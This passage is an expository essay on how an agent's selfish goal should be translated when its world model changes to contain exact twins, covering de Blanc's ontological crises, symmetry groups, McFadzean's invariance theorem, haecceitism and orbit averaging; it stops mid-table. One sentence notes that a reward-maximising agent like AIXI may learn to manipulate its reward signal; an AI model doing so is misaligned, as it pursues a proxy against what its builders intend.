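# What becomes of a selfish goal in a world model that contains exact twins of the agent: invariance and averaging over symmetries

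## What is the problem of carrying a selfish goal into a model that contains the agent's twins?

Decision theory describes an agent by a model of the world and a ranking of the ways that world might go. The model usually stays fixed while the agent decides what to do, but sometimes an agent learns that it has the wrong kind of model and replaces it. It must then carry its goal into the new model, because the goal was about things in the old one. In one narrow case, the goal is selfish and the new model contains one or more exact twins that no rule of the model can tell apart from the agent. The problem is to decide which of these individuals the goal is now about. A short argument leads to the answer that it is about the agent and its twins equally, so an egoist who discovers its own twins cannot remain an egoist.

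### Goals that lose their object

In this literature, an *ontology* is an agent's world model, which consists of the states the agent takes the world to have and the rules by which those states change and produce observations. A *utility function* assigns a number to each state or to each whole history of states, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. For a simple heating controller, the states might be the temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees, and the utility function might peak at 20. That function is defined for every temperature in the model and for nothing else.

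That is why a change of ontology causes trouble. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent's preferences are intact, but its utility function needs inputs that the new model does not supply, so the agent cannot plan until it fixes the mismatch. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

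The LessWrong article *ontology identification* describes a similar case. A designer wants a machine to make as much diamond as possible and defines diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, in a model where carbon atoms are basic objects. The machine then learns nuclear physics. The commonsense fix is to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. But the old goal doesn't determine whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, should count, because the old model had no neutrons. Whoever rewrites the goal has to make a value judgment, and the same will be true of the word "me".

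A selfish goal is incompletely specified even before the model changes. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, imagined two copies of one program in a shared environment, both with the goal "gain resources". Each copy pushes the world towards different states, so the two copies optimise different utility functions, which Skalse defines as maps from world states to numbers. Robert Miles, in a comment on Skalse's post, traced the difference to terms like "me" and "I". "Maximise the resources that I control" defines a map from states to numbers only once somebody specifies which agent "I" refers to, and the map is different for each agent. Such a goal is *indexical*, meaning that its object depends on who holds it.

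This problem is easy to miss in everyday thinking, because a person's ordinary picture of the world already marks which part is the self. A model made of particles has no such mark, so a selfish agent needs a description that picks out one clump of particles as itself. It can usually find one, based on the clump's shape, history and neighbours. But if the model contains an exact twin of the agent, every description the agent can draw from the model's rules also fits the twin.

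One way to try to avoid these problems is to define the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same when the ontology changes. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, tries to maximise the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc rejects this approach because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. That objection might not matter to a selfish agent, but there is another. Linda Linsefors observed, also under Skalse's post, that two identical reward learners each pursue their own reward signal, and that these signals are physically distinct. So the agent must specify whose reward it means if it ever has to express its goal as a goal about the world.

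### De Blanc's translation

A *goal translation* is a rule that turns a utility function on an old ontology into one on a new ontology. De Blanc proposes one for finite state models, a small class of ontologies. Each model has a finite list of hidden states, which the agent can't see directly. At each time step, the model receives a symbol for the agent's action, moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and outputs a symbol for what the agent senses, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A table of transition probabilities for each action and one table of sensor probabilities specify the whole model. The action and sensor symbols belong to the agent's body, and De Blanc keeps them fixed when the ontology changes.

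Write O₀ for the old ontology, O₁ for the new one and U for the utility function on O₀. De Blanc's idea is to match states and let the utilities follow. He looks for a function φ that goes backwards, from the new ontology to the old, so that the agent can value a new state by finding its old counterpart and reading off the utility there. The function is stochastic: it sends a new state to a probability distribution over old states, since there may be no single counterpart. The translated utility, written U∘φ, is therefore an expected value:

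(U∘φ)(y) = Σₓ φ(x | y) · U(x)

Here y is a state of the new ontology, x runs over the states of the old one, and φ(x | y) is the probability that φ assigns to x as the counterpart of y. If a new state has probability 1/2 of corresponding to an old state worth 10 and probability 1/2 of corresponding to one worth 0, it is worth 5. So when it is uncertain which old state a new state corresponds to, the goal averages over the values of the possible old states.

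What should φ be like? De Blanc lists three desiderata. The structure of the two models should determine φ, and the way in which anyone has labelled the states should be irrelevant. If the two models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, that is, a one-to-one match under which the rules of one model become exactly the rules of the other. And if the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. He grants that the second demand looks idle, since an agent has no reason to swap a model for a relabelled copy of it, but he keeps it as a special case of the third, which does matter: both models describe the same reality, so they ought to resemble each other. (In a model with symmetries the first demand can conflict with the other two, because several isomorphisms may fit equally well.)

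To find φ, he also looks for a function from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Together, the two functions should let each model simulate the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the prediction back should give a result close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction. The models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also match after translation. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, adds up the mismatches over all states and actions, and picks the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize the total.

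In his worked example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, stays put if it walks into an end wall, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The intuitive new goal is the right end of the longer corridor, though one could perhaps also defend the cell next to it, because the corridor is longer than the agent had thought.

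De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search ten times, each time starting from random values and repeatedly making small improvements. The search found several local optima. In the best one, φ maps the two end cells to the old end cells, the second cell to the old second cell, and the fourth cell to the old third. The new middle cell has no counterpart, and φ splits it almost evenly, with 0.503 going to the old second cell and 0.496 to the old third. Composing φ with the old utility gives 1 for the right-hand cell and 0 for the other four, as intuition suggests.

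The example is easy because all the old utility is on one state, which has an obvious counterpart in the new model. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same φ would have given the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about a half, and it is less clear that the agent wanted that. De Blanc also reports that translating to the other ontology and back nearly recovers the starting state. This is true for the end cells, but translating from the five-cell model to the four-cell model and back returns the middle cell to itself with a probability of only 0.276. He calls the method ad hoc and not tractable for large ontologies. It does give an explicit formula, whereas according to *ontology identification* there are no candidate formulas for the diamond problem.

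### Symmetries, orbits and twins

The agent is alone in the corridor. A model with several agents needs a notion of isomorphism that can exchange the agents themselves. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defines one for cooperation between learning agents that train separately and share no labels for their actions. An isomorphism in this sense consists of a one-to-one map on the agents, one on the states, and, for each agent, one on its actions and one on its observations. The maps must preserve the rewards and the probabilities of transitions, observations and starting states.

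An *automorphism*, or symmetry, is an isomorphism from a model to itself, a rearrangement of its parts that leaves all its rules unchanged. For the transition rule the condition reads

P(s′ | s, a) = P(gs′ | gs, ga)

where g is the rearrangement, s and s′ are states, and a lists what every agent does. In the models of Treutlein and colleagues all agents share a single reward, which leaves no room for selfishness. For selfish agents the form of the definition carries over if one drops the clause about rewards and keeps the rest.

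The *orbit* of an item is everything the symmetries can map it onto. Treutlein and colleagues discuss a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they earn 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing. Shuffling the nine levers among themselves doesn't change the game, so they form one orbit, and the tenth lever is alone in its own. Players who have no labels in common can all settle on the tenth lever because its reward is different, but the structure of the game gives them no reason to prefer any one of the nine over the rest.

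A *twin* of an agent is another individual to which some symmetry of the model maps the agent. The agent and its twins make up the agent's orbit. Human identical twins are not twins in this sense, because they have different memories and live in different places, and a full model of the world would include these differences. Two copies of a program in two rooms can be twins if the rearrangement that swaps the copies can also swap the rooms and everything else around them. If only one room has a crack in the wall, and the model records cracks, that rearrangement is no longer a symmetry.

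The rules must be symmetric, but individual states need not be. For example, a fair coin may decide which of two twins gets a prize, so that after the toss only one has it. The symmetry guarantees that every such state has a mirror state in which the twins have changed places, and that the two states are equally likely if both twins follow the same policy. In de Blanc's corridor example, the only symmetry is the trivial one that leaves everything where it is, because the agent senses something different at each end and the maps may not exchange sensations or actions. The example therefore never tests what his method does with a tie.

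### Two twins and two outcomes

The smallest case with a tie has two twins, A and B. An outcome is a pair of payoffs (a, b), where A gets a and B gets b. Swapping the twins is a symmetry of the model and sends (a, b) to (b, a). A's selfish goal is the value a, and B's is the value b.

Suppose the choice is between (10, 0) and (6, 6).

| Outcome | Value for A | Value for B | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
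| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

A prefers (10, 0) and B prefers (6, 6). Someone who cares about both equally also prefers (6, 6), whether they add or average the payoffs. Swapping A and B leaves (6, 6) unchanged but turns (10, 0) into (0, 10), so A's valuation falls from 10 to 0 although no rule of the model distinguishes the two outcomes. Because this symmetry changes its value, A's goal is not *invariant*, whereas the sum and the average are. Describing A as "the one who gets ten" does not help, since that description fits B in (0, 10).

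Suppose A previously used a model in which it believed it was alone. A state in that model was a single number x, "my payoff", and A's utility was x. In the new model, x could become either a or b. The model gives A no basis for choosing a as its own payoff, because "a" only means the payoff of whichever individual was written down first. To specify which individual it is, A has to add a mark for "I" to the model, which gives what philosophers call a centred world.

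De Blanc does not discuss twins or selfish goals, and no single publication seems to contain the whole argument below. The argument's first and fourth premises generalise his method of translation, the second describes the case, and the third strengthens his requirement that labels be irrelevant.

1. An agent that changes its ontology pursues, from then on, the utility function that its goal translation yields on the new states.
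2. The new ontology has symmetries that map the agent onto each of its twins.
3. The goal translation depends only on the structure of the models and never on labels, and for that reason the translated utility must be invariant: it must take the same value at any two states that a symmetry maps onto each other.
4. The translated utility keeps the content of the old goal. It is a weighted sum of the payoffs that could count as "mine", those of the agent and its twins, with no weight below zero and at least one above it.

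The payoffs of the agent and all its twins therefore carry the same weight, so the selfish goal has become a goal about their average or sum. A, who used to rank (10, 0) above (6, 6), now ranks (6, 6) first.

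## Why would a translated goal have to treat the twins alike?

The argument depends most on its third premise, which moves from a modest demand, that the names of states should not influence the translation, to a strong one, that the new goal must give mirror-image states the same value. There are two ways to justify this step. The first considers only the translation rule and takes a few lines of algebra, which de Blanc did not write down. The second considers what an agent can coherently value, and David McFadzean set it out in a paper of December 2025. Each needs an assumption beyond the demand about names.

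### A translation that ignores labels

Treat the goal translation as a rule Φ that takes an old model O₀ and a new model O₁ and returns the map φ from new states to old ones. Now suppose somebody renames the states of the new model, so that state y gets the name gy. The renamed model, gO₁, contains the same facts as before. If labels are irrelevant, the rule must give gy whatever it previously gave y:

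Φ(O₀, gO₁)(gy) = Φ(O₀, O₁)(y)

A rule with this property is *equivariant*, which means that transforming its input transforms its output in the same way. Treutlein and colleagues point out that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built the same kind of requirement into their general method for choosing between the equilibria of a game, on the idea that a solution should not depend on arbitrary labels.

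Next, let the renaming be a symmetry s of the new model. A symmetry leaves every table of probabilities exactly as it was, so sO₁ is not merely isomorphic to O₁ but the very same model. Since the rule receives the same two inputs in both cases, it returns the same map φ in both cases. The equation above then becomes

φ(sy) = φ(y) for every state y, or φ∘s = φ.

The translated utility is U∘φ, so it has the same value at sy as at y, which is the invariance in the third premise. The derivation uses no property of U, including selfishness. So whatever the old goal was, a rule that depends only on structure cannot translate it into one that ranks y and sy differently.

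This is a special case of a result that Xie and Smidt (2024) prove in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, a study of neural networks whose outputs rotate or reflect along with their inputs. The output of such an equivariant function must have at least the symmetry of its input. One of their examples is the energy curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which is symmetric about zero and lowest at both 1 and −1. A network that respects the reflection cannot return either point, and they expect it to return the average, 0. But 0 is the top of the hill between the two low points, so it is a bad answer to the question of where the energy is lowest.

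De Blanc's desiderata have a similar problem. The second requires φ to be an isomorphism whenever the two models are isomorphic, and an isomorphism never sends two different states to the same state. If φ(sy) = φ(y) for every y, then sy = y for every y, so s is the identity. No isomorphism can therefore satisfy the first desideratum, strictly read, in a model with a nontrivial symmetry. The third desideratum has the same problem when the old model is nearly isomorphic to a symmetric new one. A near-isomorphism sends y and sy to almost entirely different old states, but a label-free φ has to give both the same distribution.

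### Two states and one observation

A model with two states is enough to show what is lost because of the conflict. (The example uses de Blanc's criterion but is not his.) The agent has two actions, "stay" and "switch", and observes the same thing in both states. The state can represent which of two twins holds a prize, and "switch" passes the prize to the other twin. The old and new models both have this form. Under the old goal, state 1 was worth 1 and state 2 was worth 0.

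Two isomorphisms connect the models. One matches 1 with 1 and 2 with 2, and the other matches 1 with 2 and 2 with 1. Under either map, each model predicts the other's behaviour perfectly, so both maps have a mismatch of 0 on de Blanc's criterion, the best possible score. But exchanging the two new states turns one map into the other, so neither satisfies φ∘s = φ.

A map that does satisfy it must send both new states to the same distribution over the old ones. The old model has the same symmetry, so if its labels are also irrelevant, that distribution must be half and half. This map predicts badly, because any prediction that passes through the other model comes out fifty-fifty even though the true outcome is certain. The Kullback–Leibler divergence for each such prediction is ln 2. With two starting states, two actions and two directions of translation, the total is 8 ln 2, or about 5.5,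 and no choice of φ⁻¹ makes it lower. (The sensor terms, taken as de Blanc's prose describes them, add nothing because there is only one possible observation.) The translated utility is 1/2 in both states, so an agent that wanted to be in state 1 no longer cares whether it stays or switches.

This result is odd because the agent's old and new models are the same, yet the agent loses its goal by "translating" it into the model it already had. The isomorphic case, which seemed trivial before, shows how much information a strictly label-free rule discards. The agent knew which new state was its old state 1, but it cannot use that knowledge under the rule. A defender of the rule could reply that the agent has no such knowledge in a genuine change of ontology, where the new states are not the old ones under new names. That seems right for an agent that moves from classical to quantum physics,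 but it is less clear for an agent that merely learns that the world contains a copy of it.

In the two-state model, the hill-climbing search in de Blanc's program would not settle on the half-and-half map. If φ and φ⁻¹ both move from 50–50 to 60–40 in favour of the same isomorphism, the total falls from about 5.5 to about 5.2, and it keeps falling to 0 as they move further. The search would therefore tend to end at one isomorphism, and which one would depend on the random start. This prediction comes only from the shape of the criterion, and nobody seems to have run this case. If it is right, the method is label-free only in distribution. Renaming the states does not change the odds of either result, but each run still ends with a map that gives one state more weight than its twin.

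Whether that is good enough depends on how strictly one reads the demand that structure should determine φ. A strict reading excludes a random choice, and invariance follows. On a looser reading, the structure only has to determine the *set* of best maps, and the agent may then pick one. Xie and Smidt take the looser approach with their networks. Reflection swaps the members of the set {1, −1} but leaves the set unchanged, so they give the network an extra input, drawn at random from a suitable set, that allows it to output just one member. Each output breaks the symmetry, although the set of all possible outputs keeps it. Similarly, when a ferromagnet cools with no external magnetic field, the atoms in each small region line up in a uniformly random direction, because the physical laws are the same for every direction.

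So the algebra proves invariance only for a rule that must return a single map without choosing at random. Treutlein and colleagues give a practical reason to be wary of random choice. In their example, robots must avoid each other by swerving left or right, or by slowing down. If each training run settles on left or right at random, robots from separate runs crash half the time. The researchers extended an existing training algorithm with a function that breaks such ties consistently, and proved that the result was optimal for their formal version of the problem. But their aim had been to do without arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that the formal version was wrong.

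Twins who each tossed a fair coin to decide what "my payoff" means would have a similar difficulty. If A and B tossed independently, there would be only a one in four chance that both ended up pursuing their own payoffs. Otherwise, at least one would pursue its twin's. Random choice is therefore a poor way to preserve selfishness, but it is coherent, because each twin has a definite utility function after the toss.

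There is a more basic way to escape the derivation, which is to give Φ a third input. In a model with several individuals, the rule could take into account which individual is doing the translating. Write φ_A for the map that A obtains and φ_B for the map that B obtains. If s swaps the twins, freedom from labels then requires only that

φ_B(sy) = φ_A(y).

B's map must be the mirror image of A's. A may value (10, 0) at 10 and B may value (0, 10) at 10 without labels influencing either value. The derivation of invariance therefore assumes that the rule has access only to the model's structure, and that this structure does not mark which twin is "I".

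De Blanc's finite state models do contain such a mark, although he did not put it there for this purpose. The mark is the single body to which all the action and sensor symbols belong. If an action feeds A and not B, exchanging the twins would require the same action to feed B, so the exchange is not a symmetry. To get twins in the sense of the argument, one has to describe the world from outside and treat both individuals' actions alike, as the multi-agent definition of Treutlein and colleagues does. But then one has to explain why the agent's goal should be defined in the outside description. McFadzean tries to answer this question, which is more about values than about translation.

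### McFadzean's theorem

McFadzean's paper, *Why Indexical Valuation Fails Under Reflective Agency*, is self-published and names the language model ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author. *Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism*, a page of study notes, sets out the paper's definitions, theorem and proof. The page is part of a collection, *Axionic Papers* (2026), whose author describes the notes as working interpretations and refers readers to the Axionic Agency Lab for the authoritative text. The wording of the notes may therefore not be McFadzean's.

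McFadzean claims that egoism is ill-posed, which he distinguishes from its being immoral. A valuation V might give a history the value 1 if "I" survive and 0 otherwise. If only A₁ survives out of two instances of the agent, A₁ and A₂, the history is worth 1 when "I" refers to A₁ and 0 when "I" refers to A₂. McFadzean argues that no physical fact differs between the two cases, so the valuation depends on a feature of the representation.

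A rearrangement π of the entities is *model-preserving* if it produces an isomorphic model that makes the same predictions about everything non-indexical. A valuation V is *representation-invariant* if V(h) = V(πh) for every history h and every such π. McFadzean adopts a coherence postulate that if two descriptions of the world differ only by a model-preserving rearrangement and make the same predictions, a reflectively coherent agent must not value them differently just because of the rearrangement.

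His main theorem concerns two entities, a and b, that are alike in every non-indexical respect and that the model allows one to swap. Any valuation that privileges whatever "I" refers to, here a, fails to be representation-invariant. The proof starts with a history h in which a gets the favoured outcome and b does not. The egoist gives h a high value. In the swapped history πh, b gets that outcome and a does not, but the valuation still privileges a, so V(πh) is lower. But h and πh correspond to the same physical world, so the egoist has violated the postulate.

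The first condition of the theorem needs to be read charitably, as a condition on the rules of the model, which can be symmetric even when a particular history is not. If a and b had to be alike in every non-indexical respect within h itself, there would be no history in which only one of them survived, because survival is non-indexical. On the charitable reading, the mathematical part is correct, and it is the same fact as the drop in A's valuation from 10 to 0 when (10, 0) becomes (0, 10). The difficulty is the claim that the two histories are the same physical world.

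### Renaming the twins and swapping them

The word "relabelling" can cover quite different changes. Suppose that A survives, B dies, and A is the one who says "I".

| | Who survives | Who "I" refers to | Value to the egoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | A | A | 1 |
| Exchange all the names, including the reference of "I" | B | B | 1 |
| Exchange the fates and leave "I" where it was | B | A | 0 |
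| Leave the fates alone and move "I" | A | B | 0 |

The second row renames the individuals in the first by exchanging the letters, but the events are the same. The speaker survives in both rows, and the value stays at 1. An egoist who calls itself A therefore does not contradict an egoist who describes the same events with the letters exchanged. The third row is a real swap, since a different individual gets the good outcome. The fourth row, McFadzean's opening example, is a renaming of the third, so the opening example and the proof both depend on whether the speaker survives or dies.

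The proof appears to move between the two operations, renaming the twins and really swapping them. The coherence postulate is plausible because it is about renaming, which gives two descriptions of one world. But the proof needs the valuation to keep privileging a after everything else has changed places, and it does so only if "I" still refers to a. In a thorough renaming, the reference of "I" would move to b along with a's fate, and the two values would be equal. In a real swap the values do differ, but then the postulate applies only if the swapped histories have been shown to be one world, and the theorem contains no argument for that.

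Perhaps "I" is not part of the world. If the "I" column is deleted from the table, all four rows describe the same outcome, in which one twin survives and the other does not. McFadzean supports this view with an analogy. *From Parfit to Invariance*, a summary of the post in which he announced the work, compares "me" to "here" or "now" and likens its role to that of a coordinate system in physics. Physicists need coordinates, but the choice of origin is arbitrary, and no law may depend on it.

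The analogy supports less than McFadzean needs. Suppose a householder wants to know how far a fire is from her house. Moving the origin changes the coordinates of both the fire and the house, but the distance between them stays the same. She is not making a mistake about coordinates when she cares about that distance, even though she cares about it because the house is *hers*. An egoist can likewise say that it cares about a relation between itself and a payoff, and that consistent renaming preserves this relation. The analogy shows that it cannot matter whether an individual has the name "a", but not that it cannot matter to someone which individual they are. His best reply is probably that exact twins are a special case, because if no fact in the model tells two houses apart, the model does not contain the information about which is hers. This is true, but the egoist was never relying on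 the model alone for that information.

McFadzean gives an agent in this position three options. It can fix the reference of "I" arbitrarily, which he calls incoherent; it can randomise over the possible references, as de Blanc's search in effect would, which he says is no more coherent; or it can remove "I" from its terminal values, which he recommends. (He rejects several attempts to restore selfishness by redefining the self in a companion paper, which the notes in *Against the Recovery of Egoism* summarise.) But if the proof relies on an unargued step from renaming to swapping, the charge of incoherence against the first option needs further argument. A twin that means itself by "I" is not choosing between two descriptions of one situation, though whether there are two *situations* is a much older question.

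### One world or two?

In philosophy, *haecceitism* is the view that the world could have differed in which individuals play which roles without differing in any quality, such as the shapes, sizes and masses of things. Anti-haecceitists deny this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015), Sam Cowling asks, as one illustration, whether the firstborn twin could have been born second, and the second-born first, with every qualitative fact unchanged.

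If the anti-haecceitists are right, (10, 0) and (0, 10) describe the same possibility, in which one twin gets ten and the other gets nothing. A utility function on possibilities can give it only one value, so invariance follows without a postulate about coherence. A's old ranking was therefore never a utility function on possibilities. Cowling reports an argument for this view by Graeme Forbes, who asks us to suppose that everything is just as it is except that the steel tower in Paris is a different tower, with the same metal, design and history. Forbes finds this hard to make sense of, and takes that as a sign that differences of identity must rest on some other difference.

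But this argument against the egoist may achieve less than it seems to. David Lewis denied that two worlds can differ in what they represent about individuals without differing qualitatively, yet he still thought that the firstborn twin could have been the second-born. He reconciled these views by letting one world represent several possibilities. On his theory, a person could have been some way if a suitably similar individual, a *counterpart*, is that way, and the counterpart can be in the same world. The second-born twin can then represent a way that things might have gone for the firstborn. Lewis called this "haecceitism on the cheap". He also imagined a history that repeats itself forever, in which it seems possible to live in the seventeenth repetition or in the fortieth, although the two are exactly alike.

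For the selfish twin, this means that a single world can contain two positions, one with a payoff of ten and one with nothing. A utility function on worlds has to be invariant under swapping the twins, but a ranking of worlds with a marked individual does not have to be. So even if swapping the twins yields the same world, it remains open whether a rational agent's goal has to be a function of worlds.

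Cowling mentions Boris Kment among the critics of the cheap version. Kment argued in 2012 that it gives an inadequate account of chances and counterfactuals. A coin toss between the twins suggests why chance might be a problem. Before the toss, A would say that it has an even chance of getting ten. If the same possible world results whichever way the coin lands, it is not obvious what that chance is a chance of.

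Now suppose the haecceitists are right and there are two worlds. The best-known case for this is Robert Adams's 1979 example of two globes, Castor and Pollux, which are alike in every way and have always existed. In one possible continuation, Castor ceases to exist and Pollux goes on forever. In another, Pollux ceases to exist instead. No quality distinguishes the two continuations. But Adams says that for somebody who lives on Castor and has an exact twin on Pollux, the difference is between being annihilated and having somebody else annihilated instead.

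If Adams is right, the coherence postulate does not apply to the selfish twin, because the twin is comparing two worlds, not two descriptions of one. Invariance would then need a further principle, that a difference merely in who gets what must never affect value. An impartial moralist would accept this principle, but an egoist rejects it. An argument that assumes the principle therefore begs the question, and it no longer identifies a semantic error without taking a moral position.

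According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anti-haecceitists have two standard replies to cases like Adams's. They can deny that whatever we can conceive is possible, or deny that we have really conceived of what Adams describes. Much of the force of his example comes from imagining it from the inside, as an inhabitant of Castor. But someone who does this imagines being in one position and not the other, and Lewis can accommodate that within a single world. So the example is weaker evidence for two worlds than for the claim that something is at stake for the inhabitant, which is the claim the egoist needs.

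Cowling discusses the supposition that everything in the universe might have been five feet from where it is, with all distances between objects unchanged. Many people think this is no difference at all. One can agree with them about positions in absolute space and still hold that swapping two persons makes a genuine difference. This is another weakness in McFadzean's appeal to coordinates, because the fact that an origin in space is arbitrary does not by itself show that the choice between persons is arbitrary too.

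The theorem alone does not produce a goal about the twins' average payoff. McFadzean states explicitly that his result implies neither a rule for aggregating the interests of different individuals nor equal concern for them. A machine that wants only paperclips satisfies his condition, because the number of paperclips is the same whichever twin is "me". So does an agent that cares only about the larger of the two payoffs, since swapping the payoffs leaves the larger one unchanged. That agent ranks (10, 0) above (6, 6), just as A did before it learned that it had a twin. The opposite ranking requires the argument's fourth premise, that the new goal is a weighted sum of the payoffs.

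## How does invariance turn a selfish goal into an average?

Many goals treat the twins alike, including some that have nothing to do with either twin. To get a goal about the twins' average payoff, the agent has to make its selfish goal invariant by replacing it with the mean of all its versions under the symmetries. Algebraists have long used this operation. It is the only one that meets three simple conditions, though one of them, linearity, is hard to justify.

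### The group average

The symmetries of a model form a *group*. This means that doing one symmetry after another gives a symmetry, that every symmetry has another that undoes it, and that leaving everything in place counts as a symmetry. Write G for the group and |G| for the number of symmetries in it, which for now is finite. If u is a utility function on the states of the new model, its orbit average is

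(Ru)(w) = (1/|G|) Σ u(gw)

where w is a state and the sum runs over every symmetry g in G. The new value of a state is therefore the mean of the values that u gives to the state and its mirror images. Mathematicians call R the *Reynolds operator*, after Osborne Reynolds, who averaged turbulent flows over time.

The result is always invariant. Replacing w by hw, for a symmetry h, changes the terms of the sum from u(gw) to u(ghw). But gh runs through the whole group as g does, so the sum contains the same terms in a different order.

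For A and B, the group has two members, one that leaves everything in place and one that swaps the twins. A's selfish goal is u(a, b) = a, so its orbit average is (a + b)/2. Averaging reverses A's ranking of (10, 0) and (6, 6), which now score 5 and 6 instead of 10 and 6.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove that averaging splits a function into a symmetric part, which it keeps, and a part that averages to zero. For A's goal the split is

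a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

The first term is the twins' average. The second is A's interest in being ahead of B, which A loses. If that were A's only goal, A would have no goal left, because a − b averages to zero in every state.

They also prove that Ru is the closest invariant function to u, if distance is the mean squared difference and mirror-image states have equal weight. An agent that wanted to change its goal as little as possible could therefore have a reason to choose R, but this depends on measuring the change by squared differences. A's selfish goal gave (10, 0) and (0, 10) the values 10 and 0, and an invariant goal must give both the same value c. The sum of the squared differences is smallest at c = 5, which is the average. The absolute differences add up to 10 for any c between 0 and 10, so by that measure the better-off twin's payoff is as close to A's old goal as the average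 is.

Averaging has a firmer justification in machine learning. In *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026) took a trained model that predicts the motion of rod-like particles in a fluid and averaged its predictions over the eight symmetries of the square. This reduced its total error over 15 time steps from 10.81 to 7.01. Such averaging provably cannot increase the expected squared error if the true answer and the distribution of the data are both symmetric. In the selfish twin's case, the dispute is over whether the right goal is symmetric, so this guarantee gives no independent support for averaging.

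### Why the twins get equal weights

Let vᵢ(w) be the payoff of individual i in state w. If a symmetry moves i into the position of another individual, written gi, the payoff should move too:

v_{gi}(gw) = vᵢ(w)

If a state is good for A, its mirror image is equally good for B. So vᵢ(gw) is the payoff in w of the individual whom g moves to i's position. When R averages i's payoff over the group, each term is therefore the payoff in w of i or one of its twins.

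To find the weights, count how many symmetries move a given twin j to i's position. If h is one of them, the others are h followed by any symmetry that leaves i where it is. Their number is therefore the number of symmetries that leave i where it is, which is the same for every j. The *orbit-stabiliser theorem* expresses this count as a product: |G| is the number of individuals in i's orbit times the number of symmetries that leave i in place. If the orbit has n members, each gets a weight of 1/n:

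(Rvᵢ)(w) = (1/n) Σ vⱼ(w), summed over every j in the orbit of i.

Suppose four twins live at the corners of a square building. The square has eight symmetries, four rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) and four reflections. Only the rotation that moves nothing and the reflection in the diagonal through A's corner leave A where it is. For each of the other corners, two symmetries take A there, so each twin's payoff appears twice among the eight terms and gets a weight of 2/8, or 1/4. The weights are equal even though A lives next door to two of its twins and diagonally across from the third.

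Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C, and the only symmetry apart from the trivial one swaps A and B. A's goal becomes (a + b)/2, which gives no weight to c. Offered a choice between payoffs of (6, 6, 0) and (5, 5, 100), A picks the first and C gets nothing. C has no twin, so its orbit contains only itself and its goal stays selfish. The argument extends an agent's concern only to its twins. Welfare economists usually demand more. In *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020), the anonymity condition requires a planner to be indifferent when any two generations swap levels of well-being, whether or not they are otherwise alike.

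### The only rule of its kind

Suppose the agent starts with a provisional goal u on the new model, such as "A's payoff". It had to pick a label to write u down, and it now needs a rule T that turns u into its final goal. Three conditions on T seem reasonable.

1. T is linear: T(αu + βv) = αT(u) + βT(v) for any numbers α and β. The agent can translate the parts of a goal separately and add up the results.
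2. T ignores the symmetry. If ug is the mirror-image goal, which gives w the value u(gw), then T(ug) = T(u).
3. T leaves invariant goals alone: if u is invariant, then T(u) = u.

For A and B, these conditions determine T(v_A) and T(v_B). The goal v_A + v_B is invariant, so T does not change it, and by linearity T(v_A) + T(v_B) = v_A + v_B. Since v_B is the mirror image of v_A, T(v_A) and T(v_B) are equal, so each is (v_A + v_B)/2.

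In the general case, Ru is invariant, so T(Ru) = Ru. By linearity, T(Ru) is also the mean of T(ug) over all g in G, and each of these terms equals T(u). So T(u) = Ru. Maithani (2024), in *Splitting the difference*, defines the Reynolds operator by these conditions and cites a theorem that it is unique for a large class of groups, including all finite groups. The theorem is about polynomials, and nobody seems to have applied it to the goals of agents.

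Each condition rules out some choices of T. Without the third, T could send every goal to zero, leaving the agent indifferent to everything. T could also turn A's goal into a + b, which ranks outcomes the same way as the average while the number of twins is fixed. Without the second, T could leave every goal unchanged, so A would still be selfish, or it could give A's own payoff nine tenths of the weight.

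Requiring the final goal to be invariant is not enough to replace the second condition. A rule could first rearrange each state so that the larger payoff comes first, and then apply u. This rule is linear, leaves invariant goals unchanged, and produces only invariant goals. But it turns "A's payoff" into "the payoff of the better-off twin" and "B's payoff" into "the payoff of the worse-off twin", so the final goal depends on which label the agent happened to pick. The rule is a simple case of what Zhou and colleagues call frame averaging, which they point out generally differs from the Reynolds operator. The algebra of label-free translation showed only that the final goal is invariant, so the second condition needs a separate justification. The natural one is that the choice between A and B was arbitrary and should not affect the result.

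### The best-off twin and the worst-off twin

If T doesn't have to be linear, it could take the maximum or minimum over the mirror images instead of the mean. Under either rule, applying the symmetry to a goal makes no difference to the result, and goals that are already invariant stay the same. The maximum turns A's selfish goal into the payoff of the best-off twin, and the minimum turns it into the payoff of the worst-off.

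| Goal | (10, 0) | (6, 6) | (10, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Payoff of the best-off twin | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Payoff of the worst-off twin | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| At least one twin gets 8 or more | 1 | 0 | 1 |

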